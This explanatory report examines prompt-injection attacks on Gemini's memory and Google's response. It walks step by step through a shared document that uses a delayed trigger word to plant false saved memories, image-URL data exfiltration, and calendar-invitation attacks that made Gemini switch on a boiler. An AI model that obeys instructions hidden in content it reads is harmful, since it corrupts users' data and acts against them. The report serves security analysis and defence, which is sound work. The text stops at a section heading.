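# How Google has handled attacks on Gemini's memory

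## What does Gemini remember about a user, and how does information get in?

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, available on the web, on phones, in the Chrome browser and in cars. It answers questions, searches a user's email and files, and does small jobs such as scheduling a meeting. Since November 2024, Google has added features that let Gemini keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, so a vegetarian doesn't have to mention their diet every time they ask for a recipe. Security researchers have shown that attackers can use a malicious document or message to plant false information in Gemini's memory.

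Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The model keeps nothing when a conversation ends. If Gemini knows on Thursday what a user typed on Monday, Google's software stored some text on Monday and gave it to the model with Thursday's question. Engineers call the text the model is given at any one moment its context. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a security study of Gemini, distinguishes two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the content of the current conversation. Long-term memory is what the user has asked Gemini to save, plus what Gemini can fetch from the user's files, emails and meetings.

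The model receives stored facts, the user's request and any document the request concerns as one stream of text. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to treat what follows as material to work on, but nothing strictly prevents it from acting on a sentence in the document as if the user had typed it. The security company Kaspersky argues in *Attacks on Gemini* that language models will always struggle to tell commands from data and that no reliable fix exists. The claim about the future is a prediction, but the problem is already serious enough that Google builds its defences around it.

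Gemini can draw on saved info, past chats, and data from connected Google apps. These three stores differ most in who can write to them.

### Saved info

Saved info is a list of short statements about the user's life and preferences. The user can type an entry on a settings page or ask Gemini to add one during a chat. Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car" and "Always give me vegetarian recipes". The settings page also shows the whole list, and the user can edit or delete any entry.

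Gemini reads the list when it writes later answers and when it completes scheduled actions and tasks. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), an entry stays until the user deletes it. When an answer draws on the list, the sources below it usually include the label "Your saved info", though Google warns that the label sometimes appears by mistake. Google also blocks an entry if its systems detect a possible breach of its terms of service. That check is for prohibited content, so it may not catch a harmless-looking falsehood about where the user lives.

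Only the user is supposed to write to this list, but the two routes into it are not equally secure. On the settings page, the user fills in a form and clicks Submit. In a chat, the model has to interpret a sentence as a request to remember something and then trigger the software that saves it. Software that a model can trigger this way is called a tool. The model produces a request in a fixed format, and the program around it carries it out. Gemini has many tools. As Nassi and colleagues describe the system, one model plans the steps for a request and passes them to specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home. Each agent has its own tools, such as one that finds a free slot and another that sends the invitation.

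In a memory write, the assistant stores something that will affect later conversations. A write to saved info happens when the user submits the form or when the model calls the tool that saves an entry. An attacker who cannot reach the form may still be able to influence the model.

### Past chats

Gemini can draw directly on past chats, without anyone having to save an entry. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced the first version in February 2025 for paying subscribers, who could ask Gemini to pick up or summarise an old conversation. In August 2025, Google let Gemini learn details and preferences from old chats unprompted. This setting was on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

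Two settings control this. Keep Activity determines whether Google saves a user's conversations in the account's activity history, though Google still holds new conversations for 72 hours when the setting is off. The past-chats setting, which Google now calls Memory, determines whether Gemini uses the stored conversations to build a profile of the user. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* gives the example of a user who mentions being lactose intolerant, after which Gemini avoids recommending milk products. Gemini remembers this from ordinary conversation without being asked to, which makes the new memory harder to notice than a new line in a list.

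Gemini's stored activity includes files and screens that the user shared as well as typed messages, and Google lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates. Google's description of the profile does not distinguish the user's own words from those in a document the user uploaded. Users could reasonably want that distinction, since a stranger may have written the document.

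Since March 2026, users have also been able to bring information into Gemini from a rival assistant, using tools introduced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). The user copies a suggested prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows about them, and then pastes the summary into Gemini, which analyses and saves it. Users can also upload a complete chat history as a ZIP file. Another company's model therefore writes part of what Gemini stores, and any error in the old assistant's memory, planted or accidental, could carry over. This risk is inferred from how the import works, not from a documented attack.

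Users can find their past conversations in Gemini's side panel if Keep Activity is on, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. The profile that Gemini derives from those conversations was much harder to inspect until November 2026, when Google began to roll out a page called Memory summary. The page sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and lets users correct or remove them, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026).

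Gemini uses this store whenever it finds the material relevant, even if the user doesn't mention the earlier conversation. By mid-2026, its voice mode, Gemini Live, could also use past chats and some connected apps, at first for English speakers in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade*.

### Data from connected Google apps

The information in this store sits outside Gemini, in services that the user already has. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, launched the current version in January 2026 as an optional beta. On a help page from the same period, Google lists four groups of services that a user can connect:

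- Google Workspace, which covers Gmail, Calendar and Drive
- Google Photos
- Search services, including Maps and Shopping
- YouTube history

Gemini already had simpler connections. It could look up an email or a file on request, and in March 2025 *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) announced an experiment that tailored answers to a user's past searches.

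Outsiders can add content to much of this store. Anyone who has a user's address can send an email or a calendar invitation, and anyone can share a document. Nassi and colleagues used these channels in their attacks. Search and YouTube histories mostly record what the user did, so a stranger would have more trouble adding to them.

A whole mailbox is too big to give to the model. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) describes Google's solution, "context packing", in which a separate system picks out the emails, photos or searches most relevant to a request and gives the model only those. Woodward's example is a request about tyres for a family minivan. Gemini found the number plate in a photo and the van's trim level through Gmail, and it suggested all-weather tyres after finding pictures of family road trips. A user who asks such a question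 does not choose which messages the model will read.

The user can see the underlying material in Gmail, Photos and the other services, and Gemini tries to indicate which of it an answer relied on. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget a fact from a connected app to disconnect the app and also delete every chat that contains the fact, because a past chat can preserve it after the app is disconnected. A line from an email can therefore remain in past chats if Gemini once repeated it in an answer.

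### Names and dates

Google has renamed these features several times, and some of its help pages still use old names. According to the company's privacy notice as of October 2026, the feature first called saved info is now "Instructions for Gemini", though users in some regions still see the older name. "Past chats" is now "Memory". The settings page that Google called "Personal context" in 2025 is now "Personal Intelligence", and it leads to the Memory switch, the Memory summary and the list of connected apps. Older help text still directs users to "Personal context". The two names also overlapped in the product. *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (Li, 2026) described a "Personal context" page reaching free users six weeks after Personal Intelligence launched for subscribers.

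Google's Memory setting covers past chats, but Nassi and colleagues, whose study predates that setting, use "long-term memory" to mean saved info and Workspace data.

The table gives the main steps. Its sources for the start of saved info are The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers* and Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025). Its source for the August 2025 change is 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’*.

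| Date | Feature or new name | Who got it at that point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Saved info | Gemini Advanced (paying) subscribers, in English | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | Recall of past chats on request | Gemini Advanced subscribers | Citron |
| February 2025 | Saved info, wider release | Free users, gradually | Android Authority |
| August 2025 | "Personal context" page, with automatic use of past chats | Selected countries, on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model | 9to5Google |
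| January 2026 | Personal Intelligence, with connected apps | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra | Woodward |
| February 2026 | Past chats, wider release | Free users worldwide, except in Europe | Li |
| March 2026 | "Past chats" renamed "Memory" | Gradual change in the app | Sanglaji |
| November 2026 | Memory summary | US adults with a paid Google AI plan | Keverenge |

Who has access to these features is less certain than what they are called. 9to5Google reported in August 2025 that automatic use of past chats was going to both free and paying users, but Li, writing for the same outlet in February, reported that it was starting with subscribers. Keverenge opened the Memory summary on a free account outside the United States, although Google's stated limits should have prevented this.

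### How a stranger's text can become a stored entry

The attacks on these stores use indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read for the user, such as a document, an email or a notification. It is "indirect" because the user, not the attacker, brings the text to Gemini by asking about it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an attack may need no input from the user at all, and concedes that the problem can't be solved once and then set aside. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, written for ordinary users, compares the threat to phishing and malware.

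Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise the day's email. One message is an advertisement from a removal firm that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to remember that the user has moved to Leeds. If Gemini treats this as a request and calls the tool that saves an entry, it performs a memory write, and the user's saved info now contains a statement the user never made.

A bad summary would have done less damage than the entry about Leeds. On their study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe the poisoning of a single session as transient and designed to trigger one malicious action. The user could also have checked the summary against the emails. The entry about Leeds outlasts the conversation and affects answers on other subjects, perhaps weeks later, when the user has forgotten the advertisement. Gemini might recommend a dentist in the wrong city or, if the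 user has given it a task to complete, pass on the wrong location to a business. The label "Your saved info" could then mislead the user, because it correctly identifies the store Gemini used but implies that the user filled it.

A false entry can also spread through stored chats. Once Gemini has mentioned Leeds in an answer, the past-chats feature may draw on that answer even after the user has deleted the original entry. This is an inference from how information passes between the stores, and Google has not described it happening.

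Gemini can be wrong about a user even without an attack. Woodward describes a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini infers that the parent loves golf, but it is the son who plays. The parent will probably notice the mistake as soon as golf comes up, and can correct it with a sentence. An attacker, however, can choose a falsehood that the user is unlikely to notice.

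## How did a shared document plant a false memory in Gemini?

In late 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, carried out an attack much like the removal firm's advertisement. Google had opened saved info to paying subscribers on 19 November, according to its *Release updates* (2025). Rehberger bought a month's subscription to test whether a document could alter the list, and found that it could. He told Google in December and published the attack in February 2025 on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

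Gemini already had a defence against this. It generally did not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content (content a stranger might have written), and the tool that saves memories appeared to be one of them. Rehberger inferred this rule from Gemini's behaviour, so its exact terms are uncertain. If he was right, simply putting a request to remember something in a document would not have worked.

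He got around the rule with delayed tool invocation, in which the hidden instruction takes effect only after the user's next reply. The action then looks like something the user asked for.

### The attack step by step

The test document was mostly ordinary text about Albert Einstein, with Rehberger's instructions at the top. The attack went as follows:

1. The user uploads the document and asks Gemini for a summary.
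2. Gemini summarises the Einstein text normally, but it also obeys the instructions about how the summary should end. It adds a conditional sentence: if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no", save certain facts about them.
3. On a new line, Gemini claims to know much more about Einstein and asks whether the user would like to hear it.
4. The user answers "yes". Gemini takes the answer as consent to the save, calls the memory tool and stores the attacker's facts.

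Rehberger chose harmless details. According to the new entries, the user was nicknamed Wunderwuzzi, was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed that the earth is flat. He later found these entries on the saved info page. To check that they affected later answers, he asked Gemini about his age, and it used the planted one.

When Gemini produces the summary, it only generates text, as the user asked, so the guard has no tool call to block. Gemini saves the false memory one message later, when the user has just typed something.

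The closing question makes a one-word answer likely. The trigger words include "no", so declining the offer also triggers the save. A user who ignored the question and asked about relativity might have avoided it, since that reply contains none of the trigger words. Rehberger compares the trick to phishing because the attacker has to get the user to continue the conversation, which he thinks is probably not difficult.

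### Why the guard failed

Each turn of a conversation with Gemini consists of a message from the user and Gemini's response. The guard seems to have applied only to the turn in which untrusted content arrived. In the demonstration, it was on during the first turn, when Gemini read a stranger's document, but off during the second, when the only new text was the user's "yes".

The document's influence lasted longer than that because Google's software gives the model the earlier conversation again at every turn. When Gemini processed the "yes", its input also included the conditional sentence, which by then was in Gemini's own summary as well as the uploaded file. A filter that screened files but not Gemini's earlier answers would have missed the copy in the summary.

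Nassi and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere in Gemini. In the system they describe, the agent that reads the calendar works in a private context, and only its output reaches the orchestrator, the model that plans the work. Only the orchestrator can start another agent. This should stop a malicious calendar entry from reaching other tools, such as the heating controls. But the calendar agent's output can contain an instruction, and that output stays in the orchestrator's context. In one test, the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked Gemini, which caused Gemini to switch on a boiler. The attack came through a calendar invitation and used a different tool, so the weakness was not specific to uploaded documents or memory.

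MITRE, a US non-profit, now lists the technique in its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems as *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*. According to the entry, if a system blocks certain tools during any turn with untrusted data in context, an attacker can try to bypass the block by tying the instruction to a keyword or to the user's next message.

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. An attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks. Here, the person who wrote the document exploited Gemini's permission to save facts for the user. The user did say "yes", but in answer to a question about Einstein, not to approve saving a memory.

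Google could have kept the guard on for the rest of the conversation, but blocking every memory write after an upload would also have blocked legitimate requests. For example, someone might upload a recipe, cook it, and come back to ask Gemini to remember that they like aubergines. That may be why the guard ended with the turn, but Rehberger's posts include no explanation from Google.

### The warning from 2023

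Google had known about delayed tool invocation for more than a year. Rehberger discovered it in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Google then called Gemini, and described it publicly in 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. He found that a malicious image could make the assistant immediately call some of its "extensions", the tools that linked it to other services. It called the extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but did not call the Workspace extension, which opened the user's own email and documents. In one test the assistant called four extensions in a single response and still left out Workspace. From this, Rehberger worked out that the guard existed.

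He then wrote an email instructing the assistant to respond to the user's next request, whatever it was, by searching their Drive for a document about cats and printing its contents. When he had Gemini retrieve the email, this delayed instruction entered the conversation. On his next request, Gemini called the Workspace extension and fetched the document, although he hadn't asked for it.

An attacker would gain little from this alone, because the document appeared only on the user's screen. To steal the text, the attacker also needed a way to send it out of the conversation. Google had closed one such route, described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, a few weeks earlier. A malicious Google Doc could make Bard write an image address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained words from the conversation. The user's browser would automatically try to load the image, which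 sent those words to the attacker.

Google restricted which sites Bard could load images from, but it allowed its own domains. Rehberger got past the restriction with Apps Script, a Google service that lets anyone run small programs on those domains. He reported the leak on 19 September 2023. When he asked about it on 19 October, Google confirmed it had fixed the problem.

In his 2024 post, Rehberger wrote that Google had confirmed it was tracking delayed tool invocation but that its plans were unclear. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, which relies on reporting by Ars Technica, gives the fullest account of what Google did next. Google limited Gemini's ability to render links and took no further steps against delayed tool invocation, because no known way of getting data out remained.

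Techzine reports that Google limited links after the delayed-call demonstration. But Rehberger dates the image fix to about a month before he reported the delayed call. Techzine may have reversed the order, or Google may have tightened link rendering a second time. Either way, the delayed call still worked in December 2024.

Google's approach made some sense for tools that only read. If Gemini opens a document about cats and nobody else can see it, the user is only inconvenienced. The approach makes much less sense for tools that change something. Rehberger warned in 2024 that a new extension able to write data would make the technique far more serious, and Saved info gave Gemini such a tool about a year after his first report. A false memory can do harm without any data leaving the account. The existing guard apparently covered the memory tool, so Google had probably considered prompt injection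 when it built the feature, but it left open a bypass it already knew about.

Another of Rehberger's reports suggests that Google was quicker to stop leaks than to stop manipulated answers. In June 2023 he showed Google that a malicious document could make the AI features in Google Docs produce a scam message with a phone number for the reader to call. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a survey of his own attacks on AI products, listed the problem as unresolved a year and a half later. Two cases from one researcher are weak evidence of a policy, but they fit Techzine's account.

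### What the demonstration leaves uncertain

Rehberger published one document, screenshots and a video, but did not say how many attempts the attack took or how often it succeeded. Those figures matter because language models respond differently to small changes in wording, and his 2023 attack on Bard had needed ten tries to work. The memory attack was clearly possible in late 2024, but its reliability is unknown.

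Nassi and colleagues discussed memory poisoning in their study but cited Rehberger's demonstration instead of repeating it. One of the three researchers, Or Yair, works at the security company SafeBreach, whose *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) later disclosed that delayed invocation had worked on Gemini's other tools during the study but had never produced a saved memory. Google may have strengthened the memory tool's protections by then, or Rehberger's wording may have worked better than theirs.

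For Rehberger's attack to work, the victim also had to upload the file, ask for a summary and then reply with a trigger word. He suggested that email attachments and shared Google Docs could carry the same instructions, but he demonstrated the memory attack only with an uploaded file.

An attentive user had two chances to spot the attack. The conditional sentence was visible in the middle of Gemini's answer, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entries. Someone skimming a four-line summary would probably see an odd sentence about a 102-year-old. Rehberger expects this visibility to protect users less as models handle longer texts, because a stray instruction is easier to miss in a long answer.

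Within about a month of Rehberger's post, many more people had both features his attack relied on, because Google extended them beyond paying subscribers. According to Google's release notes, document upload became available to all users on 20 February 2025, and saved info began to reach free users in more than 40 languages on 13 March. Android Authority had reported the wider release of saved info in February. Workspace and education accounts still did not have saved info.

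Users can delete planted memories in a few clicks once they know about them, but some coverage overstated the damage. Techzine called the memories permanent, and OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, referred to permanent corruption.

Earlier in 2024, Rehberger had carried out more extensive attacks on the memory of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. There he also planted false memories that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and OpenAI did not require the user to approve a new memory. He then stored instructions as memories. One set made ChatGPT's Mac application send everything the user typed, and every answer, to an outside server. Another made ChatGPT refuse to answer any more questions.

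He did not publish an equivalent for Gemini. One would plausibly have worked, because saved info is designed to hold standing instructions, such as a request for vegetarian recipes. Nassi and colleagues describe an entry that would make Gemini promote a particular Kickstarter project in every conversation, but they did not test it.

### What Rehberger recommended

Rehberger made three recommendations, one for users and two that only Google could carry out. He advised users to check their saved info regularly, be careful with documents from sources they don't trust, and watch for the save notice. This advice requires nothing from Google, but it mostly helps after a false entry is already in the list.

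He also wanted Gemini to ask for explicit confirmation before it stores any new memory. In the demonstration, asking the user separately whether to save an age of 102 would have exposed the attack, provided that Google's software displayed the question and the model could not answer it for the user. The question would have had to specify what was being saved, because a bare request to continue would have been no better than the one about Einstein. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger advises developers to show the user what the tool is about to do, and with what data, before it acts.

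His last recommendation was to detect and block delayed tool invocation itself. Once untrusted content has entered a conversation, Gemini should require confirmation before every sensitive tool call, however many turns have passed. This directly addresses the flaw in the guard, and it would protect email and home controls as well as memory. It is also less restrictive than an outright block, since the user with the aubergines could still save the preference by approving it. The drawback is that people who work with documents all day would see prompts constantly, and some would start to approve them without reading. Google rated the risk of the memory attack as low and had not announced a fix when Rehberger published.

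## Why did Google rate the report low, and does the rating hold up?

Google classed Rehberger's finding as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. It explained the rating to the news site Ars Technica in a statement reprinted in Fudzilla's *Researcher gives Google Gemini dementia* (2025). Google considered an attack unlikely because the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the hidden instruction. It considered the impact low because Gemini's memory "has a limited impact on a user session". It also argued that the method did not scale.

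Rehberger disputed Google's assessment of the impact more than its assessment of the likelihood. On Embrace The Red, he conceded that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that one could still do significant harm to its victim by influencing later conversations and decisions. In comments quoted by Fudzilla, he compared a false memory to memory corruption in ordinary software, where a bug overwrites data that a program relies on. He suggested that an assistant with a corrupted memory might hide information from its user, refuse to discuss a topic or spread misinformation. He gave Google credit for displaying a notice when Gemini saves an entry, but expected many people to ignore it.

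These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Google was estimating the harm across its users, while Rehberger was estimating the harm to one victim. A rare attack can do little damage overall and still be serious for someone who gets bad advice because of it.

In its internal record of the report, Google left open the possibility that the product team would fix the flaw anyway. Rehberger promised to amend his post if he learned of a change. A copy from February 2026, a year after publication, contains no amendment. Google may still have changed Gemini without telling him. SafeBreach later tried to save a memory by similar means and failed, which is some evidence of a change.

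### How Google grades a report

Google receives, rates and pays for outside security reports through its Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). In early 2025, a separate branch of the programme handled abuse risks, which are features that can cause unexpected damage when used in unexpected ways. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes these from security vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities require a fix, but abuse risks often come with useful features, so Google tries to prevent people from exploiting those features at scale. One example is a social app that lets people check which of their contacts have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the app to build a huge database of users.

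This classification probably explains much of the outcome, including the open ticket and the emphasis on scale, but it only partly fits the memory attack. Although saving a fact on request is a useful feature, a guard that stops working after one message looks more like a loophole.

Google's reward panel grades an abuse report on probability and impact. For probability, it considers what the attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim is to notice. For impact, it considers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. The two grades then set the reward:

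| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Credit in the hall of fame |

A Low/Low report earns no money under the standard table, though the panel has discretion over the final amount. Raising one of the two grades to medium would have earned $100 to $500. The rules don't tie the grade to a deadline for a fix, so the table alone can't show how much the low rating delayed the fix.

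The rules also cover prompt injections that are "invisible to victims" and change the state of the victim's account. Rehberger's attack changed the account, but the user could see both the conditional sentence in Gemini's answer and the save notice, so Google could rate the attack low under its own criteria. Google also does not pay for reports of problems it already knows about, and it had known about delayed tool invocation since 2023.

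Google took another report about saved info more seriously. In April 2025, the security company Tenable told Google that a malicious web page could make Gemini's browsing tool leak a user's saved info and location. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google classified this as an abuse risk too, but in June it rated the report S2 for severity and paid a bounty. It later blocked the leak. The abuse-risk label alone therefore did not make a report low priority. The obvious difference is that Tenable's attack took data from the account, while Rehberger's added false data.

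### The October 2025 rules

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports from its abuse programme to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). A single panel now reviews them and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security criteria, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme covers attacks that cause "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment". A planted memory seems to fit that description well, although the article does not mention memory. Gemini is also in the programme's flagship tier, which has the highest rewards.

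Google ranks this kind of manipulation well below its top category. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, a summary by a news aggregator, gives these maximum base rewards:

- $20,000 for "rogue actions"
- $15,000 for stealing sensitive data
- $5,000 for "context manipulation", which appears to be the category SecurityWeek describes, and the same for enabling phishing or stealing a model

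TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the top category as changes to the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". A false memory changes the account's data, but one that gets the user's age wrong probably has no clear security impact. A false memory that led Gemini to unlock someone's front door might qualify, since Google gives a prompt injection that opens a smart lock as an example of a rewardable exploit.

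SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine also report that the programme excludes prompt injections, which is hard to reconcile with the smart-lock example. Google probably intends to exclude injections that only change what Gemini writes in a conversation, and reward those with further consequences. If so, a researcher who planted a false memory today could report it under a recognised category and earn up to $5,000. Google did not re-grade Rehberger's report under the new rules.

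### What Nassi, Cohen and Yair measured

The *Invitation Is All You Need!* study is the best available outside check on Google's rating. Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, ten days after Fudzilla's article. They wanted to change the industry's belief that attacks on AI products in everyday use pose little risk, so they had no obvious reason to play down the dangers.

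Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They gave each attack an impact score and a likelihood score, then combined the two in a grid to get a risk rating from very low to critical.

They rated financial, operational, safety and privacy harm as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, and used the worst of the four ratings as the overall impact. Safety includes mental health. A financial loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical.

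For likelihood, they averaged six factors. Each runs from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack. Almost all their attacks received the same scores:

- Equipment: 3, because an ordinary laptop is enough.
- Expertise: 2, for someone with the computing skills of a graduate.
- Window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time.
- Knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address.
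- Preparation time: 3, for less than a day.
- User interaction: 2, because the victim only has to do something routine, such as ask Gemini about their email.

They applied the method to 14 scenarios:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user over Zoom; opening the windows at home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
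| High | Abusive messages; switching on a boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the user's phone |
| Low | Disinformation planted in saved info |

The researchers' main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of their 14 scenarios fall in that range, which is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice because they delivered it by both calendar invitation and email. That would make it 11 of 15, or 73%.

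The researchers, who set out to show that the industry underestimates these risks, gave only the memory attack a low rating, which matches Google's. This agreement is limited support for Google's rating, because they had no evidence on the attack beyond Rehberger's demonstration and rated it less thoroughly than the others.

### Working out the score for a false memory

The six factor scores of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The score of 2 for user interaction assumes that the victim does something frequent. Rehberger's victim has to upload a document and ask for a summary, which most people do less often than they check their email. The researchers give asking Gemini to show recent Google Docs as an example of a less frequent interaction, which scores 1. That score would lower the average to 2.33, which counts as "likely".

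The scoring could be stricter still, since the victim must also reply with a trigger word. The researchers gave phishing a 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in personal details. The table shows the result for each choice.

| User interaction | Average | Likelihood | Risk if impact is negligible | Risk if impact is minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | Very likely | Low | Medium |
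| 1 | 2.33 | Likely | Low | Medium |
| 0 | 2.17 | Likely | Low | Medium |

The likelihood score doesn't affect the risk rating here, which depends entirely on whether the impact is negligible or minor. Nassi and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In the text, they call the safety impact of planted disinformation minor because it could affect the user's mood and wellbeing, but in their summary table they list it as negligible, which gives the low rating.

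"Minor" fits their method better. Their definition of a minor safety impact uses disinformation as its example. They also rated the impact of spam as minor, for almost the same reason, and its overall risk as medium, even though it lasted for only one conversation. It would be odd for a falsehood that persists across conversations to rank lower. "Minor" also fits on the operational scale, where it means harm that the user can easily reverse, such as a deleted meeting, because a false memory takes only a few clicks to delete. Applied consistently, their method makes Rehberger's attack a medium risk.

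The researchers also estimated how far defences could reduce the risk, using their own judgement rather than tests. For memory, they suggested stopping Gemini from updating saved info after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. They also suggested running a request with and without the outside data and, if the outcomes differ, asking the user for confirmation. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. That lowers the average to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, and makes the memory attack a very low risk whichever impact score applies.

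### How likely was an attack?

The study's score of "very likely" and Google's rating of "low" measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Most of the study's six factors concern how little effort and how few resources an attack takes to prepare, and none concerns how often it works or whether the victim notices, which is part of Google's test. Because the method averages the factors, an attack that is easy to prepare but almost always fails could still score as "very likely".

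No success rate has been published for Rehberger's attack, but Google's low rating seems reasonable for what he demonstrated. The victim had to take several steps, the warning signs were on screen, and only paying subscribers had the feature.

Google's claim about scale is weaker. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more people by sending more emails or invitations. An attacker could also send a document like Rehberger's to thousands of people unchanged, since the planted facts don't have to be tailored to the reader. Each recipient would still have to go through the same steps for the attack to work, so succeeding against many of them might be hard.

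Businesses have since tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a business favourably. The companies put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it for a summary of the page and told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools produce these buttons, and their makers market them as a way to get a website into AI systems' memory. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

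This is only indirect evidence about Gemini. Microsoft counted attempts and notes that their success varied between assistants and over time. Its sample links open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, while Gemini appears only in the search queries it offers to security teams. The method also differs from Rehberger's because the request arrives as if the user had typed it, so it needs no delayed trigger. Still, Microsoft's findings show that ordinary companies have a motive to plant memories and will do it in bulk when the tools are easy to use.

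A later attack on Gemini also needed no uploaded document. In 2026, Yair planted a false name in Gemini's memory through a phone notification (The Hacker News, 2026). Researchers found no evidence of real-world use of that attack, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. Google's low likelihood rating is therefore defensible for the uploaded-document attack in early 2025, but it doesn't apply to memory attacks in general.

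### How much harm could a false memory do?

Google's reason for the low impact grade is harder to defend. It referred to the effect on "a user session", but saved info is meant to affect later sessions. A few months later, Google (2025) acknowledged the danger to later sessions in a white paper on the security of AI agents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its warning that "memory can become a vector for persistent attacks", in which a false "fact" from a malicious document could influence an agent's behaviour in later, unrelated interactions. The white paper is about agents in general, but the example closely matches what Rehberger had done to Gemini.

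Google's low rating is better supported than the reason it gave. Rehberger planted trivial facts, and the user could delete them. The impact is only minor even under the stricter reading of Nassi and colleagues' method. A higher score would require a planted entry that caused something worse, such as a leak of private emails, which would count as critical on their scale. Rehberger had shown such a leak through ChatGPT's memory, but not through Gemini's.

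Google's later changes to Gemini further weaken the premise that the impact is limited. Google's rules consider how many users are at risk, and saved info soon became available to free users too. Scheduled tasks use saved info, so a false entry could affect what Gemini does as well as what it writes. Gemini also draws on past chats automatically, so it could continue to use a falsehood after the user deletes the entry.

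How much a planted entry changes Gemini's later behaviour is still largely a matter of reasoning, since Rehberger tested his with only one question.

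## What defences did Google build in 2025 and 2026, and do they cover memory writes?

Google rated Rehberger's memory attack low, but it treated the calendar-invitation attacks that Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported in February 2025 as urgent. It asked the researchers for 90 days to develop fixes and met them online on 6 March. On 26 June it gave them a statement for their paper that described a "focused, high-priority effort" to deal with the problems.

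In the short version, Google names three defences: user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and content classifiers that detect injected instructions. Google says it deployed them to all users before the researchers published. Some were already in development, and Google released them earlier than planned. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out most of them on the live product and recorded them on video.

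In the full version, Google says that confirmation now applies to risky operations that involve Workspace data, more than one application, or control of a device. Saved info doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The list belongs to Gemini, not to Gmail, Calendar or Drive, and Gemini can add to it without using another application or controlling a device. Google might count a save prompted by an email as an interaction between applications, but it doesn't say so.

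Google tested the defences by rerunning the study's prompts and scenarios with many variations. The study had no prompt for planting a memory because the researchers relied on Rehberger's demonstration. Google's tests therefore covered memory writes only if its staff used his attack or wrote their own.

### The five layers of June 2025

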